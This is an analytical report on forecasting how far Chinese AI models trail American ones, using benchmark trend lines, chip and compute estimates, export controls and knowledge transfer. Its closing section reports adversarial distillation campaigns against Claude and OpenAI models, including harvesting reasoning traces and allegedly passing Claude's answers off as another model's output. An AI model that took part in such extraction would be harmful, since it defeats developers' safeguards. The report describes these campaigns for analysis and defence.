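scaling01's projections from July 2026 are more careful, but they disagree completely about whether China will overtake. He fitted S-shaped curves to each country's best models on the Artificial Analysis index, and the Chinese curve rose faster. If that continues, Chinese models will pass American ones in late 2027, although his closing notes say early 2027. In separate curves for each company, Moonshot passes Anthropic in February 2027.

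He fitted straight lines to the ECI scores, and the American line was steeper, so the two never cross. The Chinese line reaches 161, his estimate of Mythos Preview's score, on 7 March 2027, eleven months after that model's launch. The 90% band around the line gives dates from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027.

This band is too narrow as a forecast because it covers only the uncertainty about where the Chinese line runs. It leaves out the uncertainty in the target of 161, although the interval for Mythos Preview was 158 to 166. At a Chinese pace of about 11 points a year, a target of 158 would move the central date to late November 2026, and one of 166 would move it to late August 2027. The band also leaves out the scatter of individual models above and below the line. Epoch AI includes that scatter in the interval around its own American trend, which widens the interval.

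If K3.1 Pro did match Mythos Preview, it did so about four months before scaling01's central date and nearly two months before the earliest date in his range.

His lines for single companies rise faster than his line for the whole country. On those lines, Moonshot reaches 161 on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai on 31 December. These dates and the later national date can't all be right, because China's best model can't reach a level later than Moonshot's best model does. The lines differ because each is fitted to a different set of models.

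A single model can also change a company's trend line a great deal. Anthropic's line rose 25 ECI points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it.

### Why the projections disagree

The Artificial Analysis index has a ceiling, which can make a follower with lower scores seem to be gaining on a leader. scaling01 checked for this effect by applying the logit. Moonshot and Z.ai still showed faster peak progress than the American companies, so the ceiling does not explain their gains.

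This is expected, since the best scores were around 60 and the logit is almost a straight line in the middle of the scale, where a rise from 40 to 50 counts exactly as much as a rise from 50 to 60. The ceiling matters more for the forecast, because an S-shaped curve has to bend before it reaches 100, and scores around 60 give little indication of where.

yaroslavvb warns that a curve starting in 2023 is also unreliable at its early end, because models from that year score so low on today's hard tests that their order is mostly noise. Cloutier and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate benchmarks for each era. On the benchmarks suited to 2023, Llama-2-70B scored 40 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76, a clear difference. But separate scales cannot give a single trend line to extend.

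The indexes also measure different things, which is probably the main reason the projections disagree. Chinese models gained most in coding and agent work, which made up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index. According to scaling01, Chinese progress on that index overtook American progress between August and October 2025, but he finds no such change on the ECI. He suspects a mixture of causes, including training aimed at well-known tests, distillation, and luck in a short period with few models.

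The starting date can matter as much as the choice of index. In Epoch AI's September data, 12 Chinese models set a new Chinese record between DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Fitting a straight line to all 12 gives a very different forecast from fitting one to the last seven:

| Chinese models in the fit | ECI points gained per year | Line reaches 161 | Line reaches 163.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
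| 12, from DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 10.7 | early March 2027 | late May 2027 |
| 7, from DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | 17.0 | early November 2026 | late December 2026 |

The longer line gives a date within a few days of scaling01's, and the shorter one agrees with the persistence forecast. Both lines fit their own models reasonably well. The second target, 163.5, adjusts for Epoch AI's refit of the index. That adjustment alone makes the longer line's forecast date almost three months later.

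The starting date also affects whether the gap seems to be growing. The American frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 10.7 for the longer Chinese trend line, so the gap appears to be growing. Since December 2025, however, the American record-holders have gained 16.7 points a year and the Chinese ones 17.0, so the gap has stayed about the same.

Epoch AI's American line reaches 168.8 on 3 December 2026. The longer Chinese line is then nearly nine months behind it, and the shorter one is between five and six months behind. The same data can therefore support the view that China is falling further behind or the view that the gap is steady.

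Neither supports a forecast of overtaking. The time until two straight lines meet is

years to parity = gap in points / (Chinese gain per year − American gain per year)

In the September data, Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 5.2 points. If Chinese models gain 17.0 points a year and US models gain 16.7, parity would take about 17 years. If one more strong Chinese release raised the Chinese rate to 20, parity would take about a year and a half. If a weak release lowered it to 16, Chinese models would never catch up. Because the forecast depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers, reasonable fits to similar data can give either "late 2027" or "never".

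Trends for single companies are even less reliable. In July, scaling01 found that Google was already behind the Chinese leaders on the Artificial Analysis index and had a poor trend. Tom's Hardware reported that by late November Google was ahead of every Chinese company on the same index.

### Breaks in the trend

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that progress will continue at its past rate, but that rate changed in 2024. Reasoning models first appeared at the frontier that September, and Epoch AI finds that the American frontier has since gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 before. Extending the older line gives Fable 5's score in 2029, but Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

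Even the date of the break is uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI put it in April 2024, months before the first reasoning model, and estimated that progress sped up by 90%. Growth in METR's task lengths sped up by 40% in October of that year. A forecaster at the time would have needed results from several more models to notice the change.

The break also invalidated a seemingly good case for Chinese parity. From September 2023 to December 2024, the best Chinese models gained about 16 points a year, while the best American models of the older kind gained about 6. At the end of 2024, DeepSeek-V3 came within two points of the best of those American models. Extending both trends would have led to a forecast of parity in March 2025.

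But OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model that scored almost ten points higher than DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek closed much of that gap with R1 in January, but at the end of March it was still five points behind Google's newest model. Chinese developers had been catching up on non-reasoning models, which American developers were moving away from.

scaling01 counts one clear break in about five years, the arrival of reasoning models, and one arguable one, when agents improved with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Neither came from making models larger, so he doubts that Kimi K3's size alone would put China on a new trend. In the September data K3 is about three points above the longer Chinese line. That could be the start of a break or just a good model, and K3.1 Pro's ECI score would help to show which.

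### Extending a percentage

Forecasters sometimes extend a percentage gap instead of a lag, so their forecasts have the faults of both the percentage and the trend line. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 9.3% in January 2024 and 1.7% in February 2025. A straight line through those figures reaches zero in May 2025. A curve that falls by the same proportion each month never reaches zero and gives a lead of 0.3% in March 2026. Stanford's figure for that month was 2.7%.

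A different curve would not have helped much. The ratings behind the two earlier percentages have no fixed zero point, so a lead of 0.3% does not correspond to any particular number of weeks. An economic model that takes such a curve as input will produce precise results about a quantity that has no fixed meaning.

### When extrapolation works

Extrapolation works best for predicting when Chinese models will reach a fixed level of capability, less than a year ahead, on a scale that does not change. The predicted date depends on the remaining distance divided by China's rate of progress. Doubtful data can shift that date by several months, as the two starting dates do, but cannot imply that Chinese models will never reach the level. Predictions of when they will overtake are much less reliable because they depend on the difference between two rates of progress.

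So far, persistence has a better record than fitted lines. Its forecasts for the 2026 matches were off by about a month on average, and its forecast for Mythos Preview may prove more accurate than scaling01's line. A fitted line can do better only after a clear and lasting change in pace, which the ECI data do not yet show.

Persistence does not account for changes in the conditions that produced the past lag, such as tighter US rules on rented chips or American companies' defences against distillation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, so persistence predicts that a Chinese model will match it in June 2027. The nine-month lag suggested by Tom's Hardware would put the match in August. Lags in 2026 varied by more than the two months between those dates, so the timing of this one match will not show whether the restrictions have worked.

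## Forecasting from chips and computing power

Developers need chips months before a model comes out, so forecasters count chips to allow for changes such as a new export rule. They add up the AI chips that Chinese developers can use, convert them to a common unit, estimate how much of that computing power goes into making new models, and translate the result into a lag. So far this method has usually predicted a longer lag than the tests show.

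### How many chips China has

The common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. A chip's H100e value is its peak arithmetic speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. In spring 2026, Aqib Zakaria used this unit in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* to count the chips available to China up to about the end of 2025:

| Source of chips | H100e, central estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
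|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | Press reports and a criminal case |
| Chinese manufacturers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known data centres, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

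The world total was about 20 million H100e, so China could use roughly a seventh of it. Excluding the chips rented abroad, its share was 9%. Google held about 5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, and the five largest American cloud companies together owned 71% of the chips that Epoch AI tracks.

A reader's comment under Zakaria's piece cites a speech in which a Chinese government official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 800,000 H100 equivalents if the official meant 8-bit arithmetic, or 1.6 million if he meant 16-bit, which an H100 runs half as fast. Only the higher figure is close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China.

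In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino instead estimated how many chips China's AI services and training runs need. He also got 2.8 million H100e, and the two men compared their results only afterwards. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Corvino's total depends heavily on one assumption. He calculated that China needs at least 558,000 H100e, then divided by 20%, his guess at the share of all Chinese AI chips that are working at any moment. A guess of 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million.

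He also seems to count some idle chips twice, because the 558,000 already includes spare capacity. His figures imply that about 271,000 H100e are in use on average. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half his published total.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The figure combines two estimates of the same flow. If it is right, smuggled chips provided about a third of the computing power inside China.

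One estimate starts outside China, with chips that went missing on the way to legitimate buyers. The cases alleged in indictments and press investigations add up to almost 300,000 H100e, and two of them, involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly nine-tenths of that. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but investigators probably miss most smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that they detect about a quarter of it, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%. This approach gives a central estimate of 530,000 H100e.

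The other estimate is based on the number of dealers inside China. Reporters found between 70 and 100 in 2024. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number by a very uncertain figure for how many chips each dealer sells in a year, which gives 700,000 H100e.

A single new case can change such estimates. Zakaria's figure for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when prosecutors accused the Supermicro employees. Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with large-scale smuggling through Malaysia, but the records do not show what was inside the servers.

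Rented capacity is even harder to estimate, because cloud companies do not say how much they rent to Chinese customers. Zakaria added up known projects in South-East Asia, the largest of them a ByteDance cluster in Malaysia, and multiplied the total to account for unreported projects. The rental market is large enough that the true figure could be much higher. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, about 9 million of the world's 20 million H100e were available for rent.

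Zakaria doubted that Chinese developers could use distant data centres for large training runs, because signals take time to travel. A reader objected that this delay hardly matters for training. Moonshot prefers to train on rented computers abroad, which supports the reader's objection.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power in Zakaria's count, so most production forecasts focus on it. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026, which is less than 4% of Nvidia's output and would be 6% if every uncertain figure turned out in Huawei's favour. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI.

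One limit on production is yield, the share of manufactured dies that work. Defects are scattered over the silicon, so a large die is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

If there were 0.2 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative rate, 26% of 6.65 cm² dies would work, compared with 45% of 4 cm² dies. These are roughly the die sizes in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose the smaller die for this reason. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines, and its best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the process Nvidia uses.

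High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is currently the tighter limit. It consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other next to the processor, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. SemiAnalysis identified HBM as Huawei's bottleneck in September 2025, and Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 shows how Huawei has worked around it:

| Ascend chips expected in 2026 | Memory | Number |
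|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half the chips use no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading a user's request, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. The chip is therefore more useful for serving customers than for other work.

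On Epoch AI's assumptions, the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese memory production should grow quickly, cutting Nvidia's advantage in memory supply from 73-fold to 11-fold, but by 2028 Nvidia would also get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte.

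American officials have underestimated Huawei before. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that it made 800,000. The two figures may partly measure different things, because Kessler was talking about production capacity and many of the 2025 chips contained processor dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea that Huawei had obtained earlier. But the number of finished chips is what matters for forecasting Chinese models, and Kessler's figure was a poor guide to it.

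### From chips to training runs

A chip never works at its peak speed for long. The computing power that goes into a model is

training compute = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips. An H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, with a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the chips averaged about 17% of their peak speed. Corvino suspects that Chinese developers understate their chip-hours and raises DeepSeek's reported hours by half.

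At V3's rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 82 million chip-hours, or about 37,000 H800s for three months. That is just over 1% of China's 2.8 million H100e, so China as a whole could carry out such a run. But a single developer might not have enough good chips in one place, or might need them for other work.

Counting in H100e can mislead because the unit measures only arithmetic speed. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, counts as 0.15 H100e, yet Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving users. H100e overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because their software is less mature than Nvidia's and they reach a smaller share of their peak speed.

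Serving users takes up much of the capacity. In January 2026 Lin, of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that meeting daily demand already used most of Chinese developers' computing power and that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much in total, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI split its computing power that year about equally between serving users and R&D.

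How developers divide their chips between uses can widen the gap. Suppose a Chinese developer has a fifth as many chips as its American rival and uses 20% of them for research and training, while the rival uses 50%. The Chinese developer then has 8% as many chips for research and training, so a fivefold gap in total chips becomes a 12.5-fold gap in chips for making new models.

Nobody outside the companies knows the actual shares. Corvino's minimum estimate assigns 128,000 H100e to training in all of China, about 15% of what OpenAI alone had for research and development. He then multiplies everything by five to allow for idle chips, and applying that factor to the training chips would remove most of the difference.

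### From computing power to months

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimate that the amount needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. A follower with less computing power can therefore reach the leader's present level by waiting for methods to improve, and gets there sooner if it also adds chips:

lag in years = ln(deficit) / ln(a × g)

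Here a is the yearly improvement in methods and g is the yearly growth in the follower's training compute. If the leader trains with ten times as much compute as the follower, and the follower's compute does not grow, the lag is ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. If the follower's compute triples every year, the lag is ln 10 / ln 18 = 0.80 years, or about 10 months.

These lags are forward-looking. To get the backward-looking lag, use the leader's growth rate as g in the same formula. If the leader's compute triples each year while the follower's stays flat, the follower is 10 months behind looking back and 15 months behind looking forward, and the gap is growing.

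The table applies the formula to several estimates of the American advantage.

| Source of the deficit | Deficit | Lag if the follower's compute is flat | Lag if it triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips available to the rest of the world and to China | 6-fold | 12 months | 7 months |
| Lin's lower figure | 10-fold | 15 months | 10 months |
| Training compute of GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 16-fold | 18 months | 11 months |
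| Lin's upper figure | 100-fold | 31 months | 19 months |

Most of these lags are too long. The observed lag averaged seven months between 2023 and 2025, and most estimates for 2026 are between three and eight. Only the mildest assumptions in the table give seven months, and they include a tripling of Chinese training compute, which is doubtful. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek used 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations for R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2 Thinking ten months later. Kimi K2 Thinking still scored almost six ECI points higher. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max may have used about 1.5 × 10²⁵, but Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. If Chinese training compute had been flat, a Chinese model should have taken about 18 months to match GPT-5, but GLM-5.1 matched it in eight.

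The sixfold rate could be wrong. Ho and colleagues derived it from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Meta used the same methods for models of different sizes within each generation, so the researchers could estimate how much extra computing power helps from the differences in capability. They attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. Their estimates for the three generations are improvements of 5, 4 and 20 times a year, with a full uncertainty range of 1 to 50. At 20 times a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be only 9 months behind, even without more chips. At 50 it would be 7 months behind, and at 1 it would never catch up without more chips.

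The formula also assumes that both sides learn of better methods at the same time. Chinese developers may do better than it predicts, because they do not have to repeat the leaders' failed experiments and can learn from the leaders' published work and, through distillation, from their models. This would explain a short lag despite a large chip deficit. The lag would then depend on access to American models as well as on chips, and could grow if either became scarcer.

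Part of the difference may come from the benchmarks used. In spring 2026, Chinese models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, close to the lag predicted for a tenfold deficit with growing compute. Counting American companies' unreleased models would also lengthen the lag. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert says he is surprised that the difference in computing power has not widened the gap between closed and open models. He still expects the closed American labs to pull ahead.

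### Kaplan's figures for Claude

The American models may have used less computing power than outsiders believed. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家.

Overestimating an American model's training compute makes the predicted lag too long. If an analyst assumes 3 × 10²⁶ operations for a model that actually took 5 × 10²⁵, the compute deficit looks six times too large, and the formula adds a full year to the lag when the follower's compute is flat. Few outside estimates for closed models are reliable enough to rule out such an error. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative and gives none for most of the recent Claude and Gemini models. It estimates that xAI's Grok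 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times its figure for GPT-5, although Grok 4 scored lower on the ECI.

Kaplan's statement does not supply the missing number because it gives only a ceiling, covers one company, and is qualified by "most", so the largest models may be exceptions. An earlier hint came from a note that Willison (2025) posted in March 2025, which reports Anthropic as saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Forecasts of who will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, such as the Metaculus question on that threshold, are therefore weak forecasts of capability.

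Kaplan's other figures show a more basic problem, which is that an estimate covering only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, misses capability a model gains later. He compared models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after that stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's version of the ECI and o1 scored 142.5. The extra capability of o1 came from later training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored 137, below o1.

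American companies may also be improving their methods faster than the sixfold rate suggests. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026) describes a chart in Anthropic's investor presentation that shows its pretraining efficiency rising from July 2024 to October 2026. Jacob Coxon, who says he left the company in September, believes Anthropic could now retrain Mythos with a fraction of the original computing power. The chart has no numbers on its vertical axis, and Omar Khattab of MIT called it empty of content. If Coxon is right and the methods stay secret, Chinese developers do not benefit from the improvement, and the formula underestimates their lag.

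### What happened after each rule change

The export rules give a rough test of how supply responds to restrictions. After Washington barred Nvidia's A100 in October 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections between chips but almost the same arithmetic speed. Washington barred those in October 2023, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20. Zakaria's figures for legal sales show what followed:

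| Period | Chip | Number sold to China | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,500 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Legal chip sales to China grew after both rules, even measured in computing power, but far more slowly than American capacity. OpenAI's capacity alone grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100 chips in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. The controls did not stop China from getting more chips, but they probably widened its computing deficit with the United States.

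In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a wider framework that would have regulated where in the world companies could install advanced chips, as CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before its main requirements took effect. In April the Trump administration had begun to require licences for the H20. Between then and July, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips in China, according to the Financial Times. The US government lifted the H20 restriction that month, but the Chinese government discouraged purchases.

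Washington went further in early 2026 and allowed sales of chips just below the best, such as the H200. Sellers must certify that total shipments to China will not exceed half of comparable shipments to American users and will not delay American orders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The think tank IFP notes that the rule gives no method for judging whether orders are delayed. Beijing reportedly asked some companies to hold off buying, and in the spring Zakaria counted no H200s because the orders were still unconfirmed. A forecaster relying only on the American rule would have expected Chinese computing power to jump.

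The rule of 19 November 2026 on rented chips requires licences for data centres outside the United States that provide Chinese companies with computing power equivalent to more than about 750 H100s. That many chips could repeat DeepSeek V3's training run in about five months, so the limit still permits small runs but not flagship models. Operators already serving Chinese customers need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and the Commerce Department will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

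In the original Reuters report, carried by The Business Times, one unnamed source blamed the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly on American safeguards against distillation. The source said that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Tom's Hardware instead reported that reduced access to chips had already made Z.ai postpone its releases. The rule can hardly have caused the existing delay, because it was only a week old and existing rental contracts could still run for months. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

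Moonshot has more to lose. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that computing capacity in China could not replace what Moonshot rents abroad, and that losing all of that rented capacity could lengthen the interval between its major models from six months to 12 or more. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe. It has also dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to The Information.

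The formula gives a rough idea of the national effect. It estimates changes in the lag better than the lag itself, because a constant error in the deficit cancels out. If Zakaria's figures are right and China lost all its rented chips, its computing power would fall by 36%, which would add two to three months to the lag on average. The effect would differ greatly between Moonshot and companies with more chips at home.

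### Delayed effect or substitution

Supporters of the controls argue that they take years to work, because chips remain useful long after a ban and developers stock up before one. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, fourteen months after Washington barred the H800s used to train it. V3 is therefore evidence of the gap in the 2022 rule, which allowed H800 sales, and a poor test of the 2023 rule. Huawei's stock of foreign dies and memory has also delayed the controls' effect. On this view, the effect should be clearer in 2027, when those stocks are gone and the rented-chip rule applies fully.

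The timing also depends on the stage of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that limits on rented chips mainly affect pretraining, and therefore the next flagship models, while safeguards against distillation affect the smaller updates between flagship releases. He expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term.

Opponents argue that the controls push China to build its own industry. Hindustan Times' *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion piece from August 2025, cites Z.ai's GLM-4.5, which came out six months after Washington put the company on a trade blacklist and runs on only eight H20 chips. This is a poor example of substitution, since the H20 is an American chip and the figure is for running the model, not training it. Huawei's output is better evidence, since Epoch AI estimates that it will almost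 double in 2026. Huawei also designed the 950PR to avoid needing a part it cannot buy. But half a million of the chips still depend on foreign memory, and doubling is slower than OpenAI's fourfold growth in each of the last two years.

Chinese chips have replaced foreign ones more in serving users than in training models. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that only two of the China-developed models it counted had been trained on Chinese chips by early 2025. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* later found that Chinese chips were running popular models and starting to be used for training. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's system, and Z.ai has also worked with Huawei, but Moonshot only plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*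 predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

Both arguments can be right over different periods. Chan thinks the shift to domestic hardware will leave Chinese developers further behind at first but less exposed to American rules later. The evidence for the first prediction is currently stronger because it comes from companies that are already short of chips. The second depends on factories and software that do not yet exist at the necessary scale. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge calls 2027 the critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs without losing too much performance. A strong model trained entirely on Ascend chips would be a reason to forecast a shorter lag, even if Huawei's total output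 remained a few percent of Nvidia's.

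## How followers learn from the leaders

Chinese developers can partly make up for their chip shortage by learning from the leaders. They can see what the leaders' models do, read published research, hire people the leaders trained, build on other companies' open models and train on the leaders' outputs. A forecaster needs to know how much each channel matters and how easily someone could close it.

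### Ideas, people and open models

When a company releases a model, its rivals learn where to spend their computing power. OpenAI developed o1 in such secrecy that only employees with clearance could discuss it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. But the release of o1-preview showed that a model trained to reason at length could beat one that answered at once, and DeepSeek R1 followed 130 days later. scaling01 lists this sort of guidance among the possible reasons for China's catch-up. Forecasters can track its effect by measuring how long Chinese developers take to release their first version of each new kind of model. An American company could withhold this guidance only by hiding what its models can do, which is difficult while it is selling them.

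Published methods probably help followers less than they once did. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) notes that American companies keep the design of their leading models mostly secret. Lambert writes in *What comes next with open models* (Interconnects) that frontier progress now comes from combining many small and medium improvements, which takes good infrastructure and a lot of money. Followers cannot get either from a paper. Forecasters can track how much technical detail American companies publish with each major release. If the amount keeps shrinking and Chinese models still keep pace, published methods were not the main source of their progress.

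Researchers who change jobs, such as Yao Shunyu, who used to work at OpenAI and is now at Tencent, take unpublished know-how with them. These moves are usually public, but outsiders cannot tell how much useful knowledge went with the researcher. Both American and Chinese organisations are making it harder for knowledge to spread this way. OpenAI has restricted what its own staff can see, China reportedly advises AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States, and DeepSeek's staff have reportedly had to hand in their passports.

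Chinese developers also learn from each other's open models. DeepSeek-V2 introduced a way of compressing the working memory that a model keeps of earlier text, and Moonshot used the same technique in Kimi K2. An advance by one company is soon available to the others, and forecasters can see this by comparing the designs of successive models. This sharing would end if the leading Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights. The open models also help American companies such as Thinking Machines, which reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling.

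### What distillation transfers

In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher" model. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, which the large American developers founded, describes the method as a cheap way to move skills between models. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that a student can learn from the teacher's answers, its reasoning, or its judgements about which answers are better.

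Training a model only on a stronger model's answers may transfer little of the stronger model's ability. In one early experiment, using six times as much imitation data barely improved a 13-billion-parameter model's knowledge, programming or mathematics. The model mostly learned the stronger model's style and tone. One likely reason is that ordinary answers show little of the reasoning behind them.

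OpenAI tested how much student models gain from a teacher model's exact reasoning. It started several students from the same pretrained model, then trained some on only what users normally see (final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use) and others on the teacher's exact reasoning. The students trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks and kept an advantage after further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

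Experiments in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) suggest that distillation can also improve a student model in subjects that the harvested exchanges barely cover, such as biology or cybersecurity, because better reasoning helps with nearly every task. Both companies want stronger action against distillation, so they have a reason to stress how well it works.

Lambert is more sceptical about distillation. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he points out that training on a teacher's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons that researchers have trouble predicting, so a developer needs good researchers to benefit. He also thinks distillation is less useful for agents, because the valuable part of their training is now the practice environments in which a model attempts tasks and gets scored, and the company that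 builds those environments can keep them hidden. Distillation doesn't replace pretraining either, so the student's developer still needs a lot of chips.

### What the American side has reported

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether the company had taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models. A year later, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American work, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

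Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, gave the first detailed figures. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges with Claude to the Chinese developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Their requests concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

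In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers and gave much larger counts for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Rough average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
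| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own models'. If so, someone testing a Chinese model through its developer's own service could be measuring Claude instead. Anthropic does not say that this happened during any benchmark test. CAISI avoided the risk by running DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights itself.

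The US government's most detailed statement on distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 8 September 2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They also argue that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

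The agencies list a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train V3 and R1, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. But both of those models came out after V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025). The agencies may mean later updates of V3 and R1, in which case the list is little evidence of how DeepSeek first caught up. The list also omits o1, the American reasoning model that R1 matched.

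On 30 September OpenAI linked Moonshot to a campaign to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports about 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July, some of which failed. Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, so those requests could only have helped a later model.

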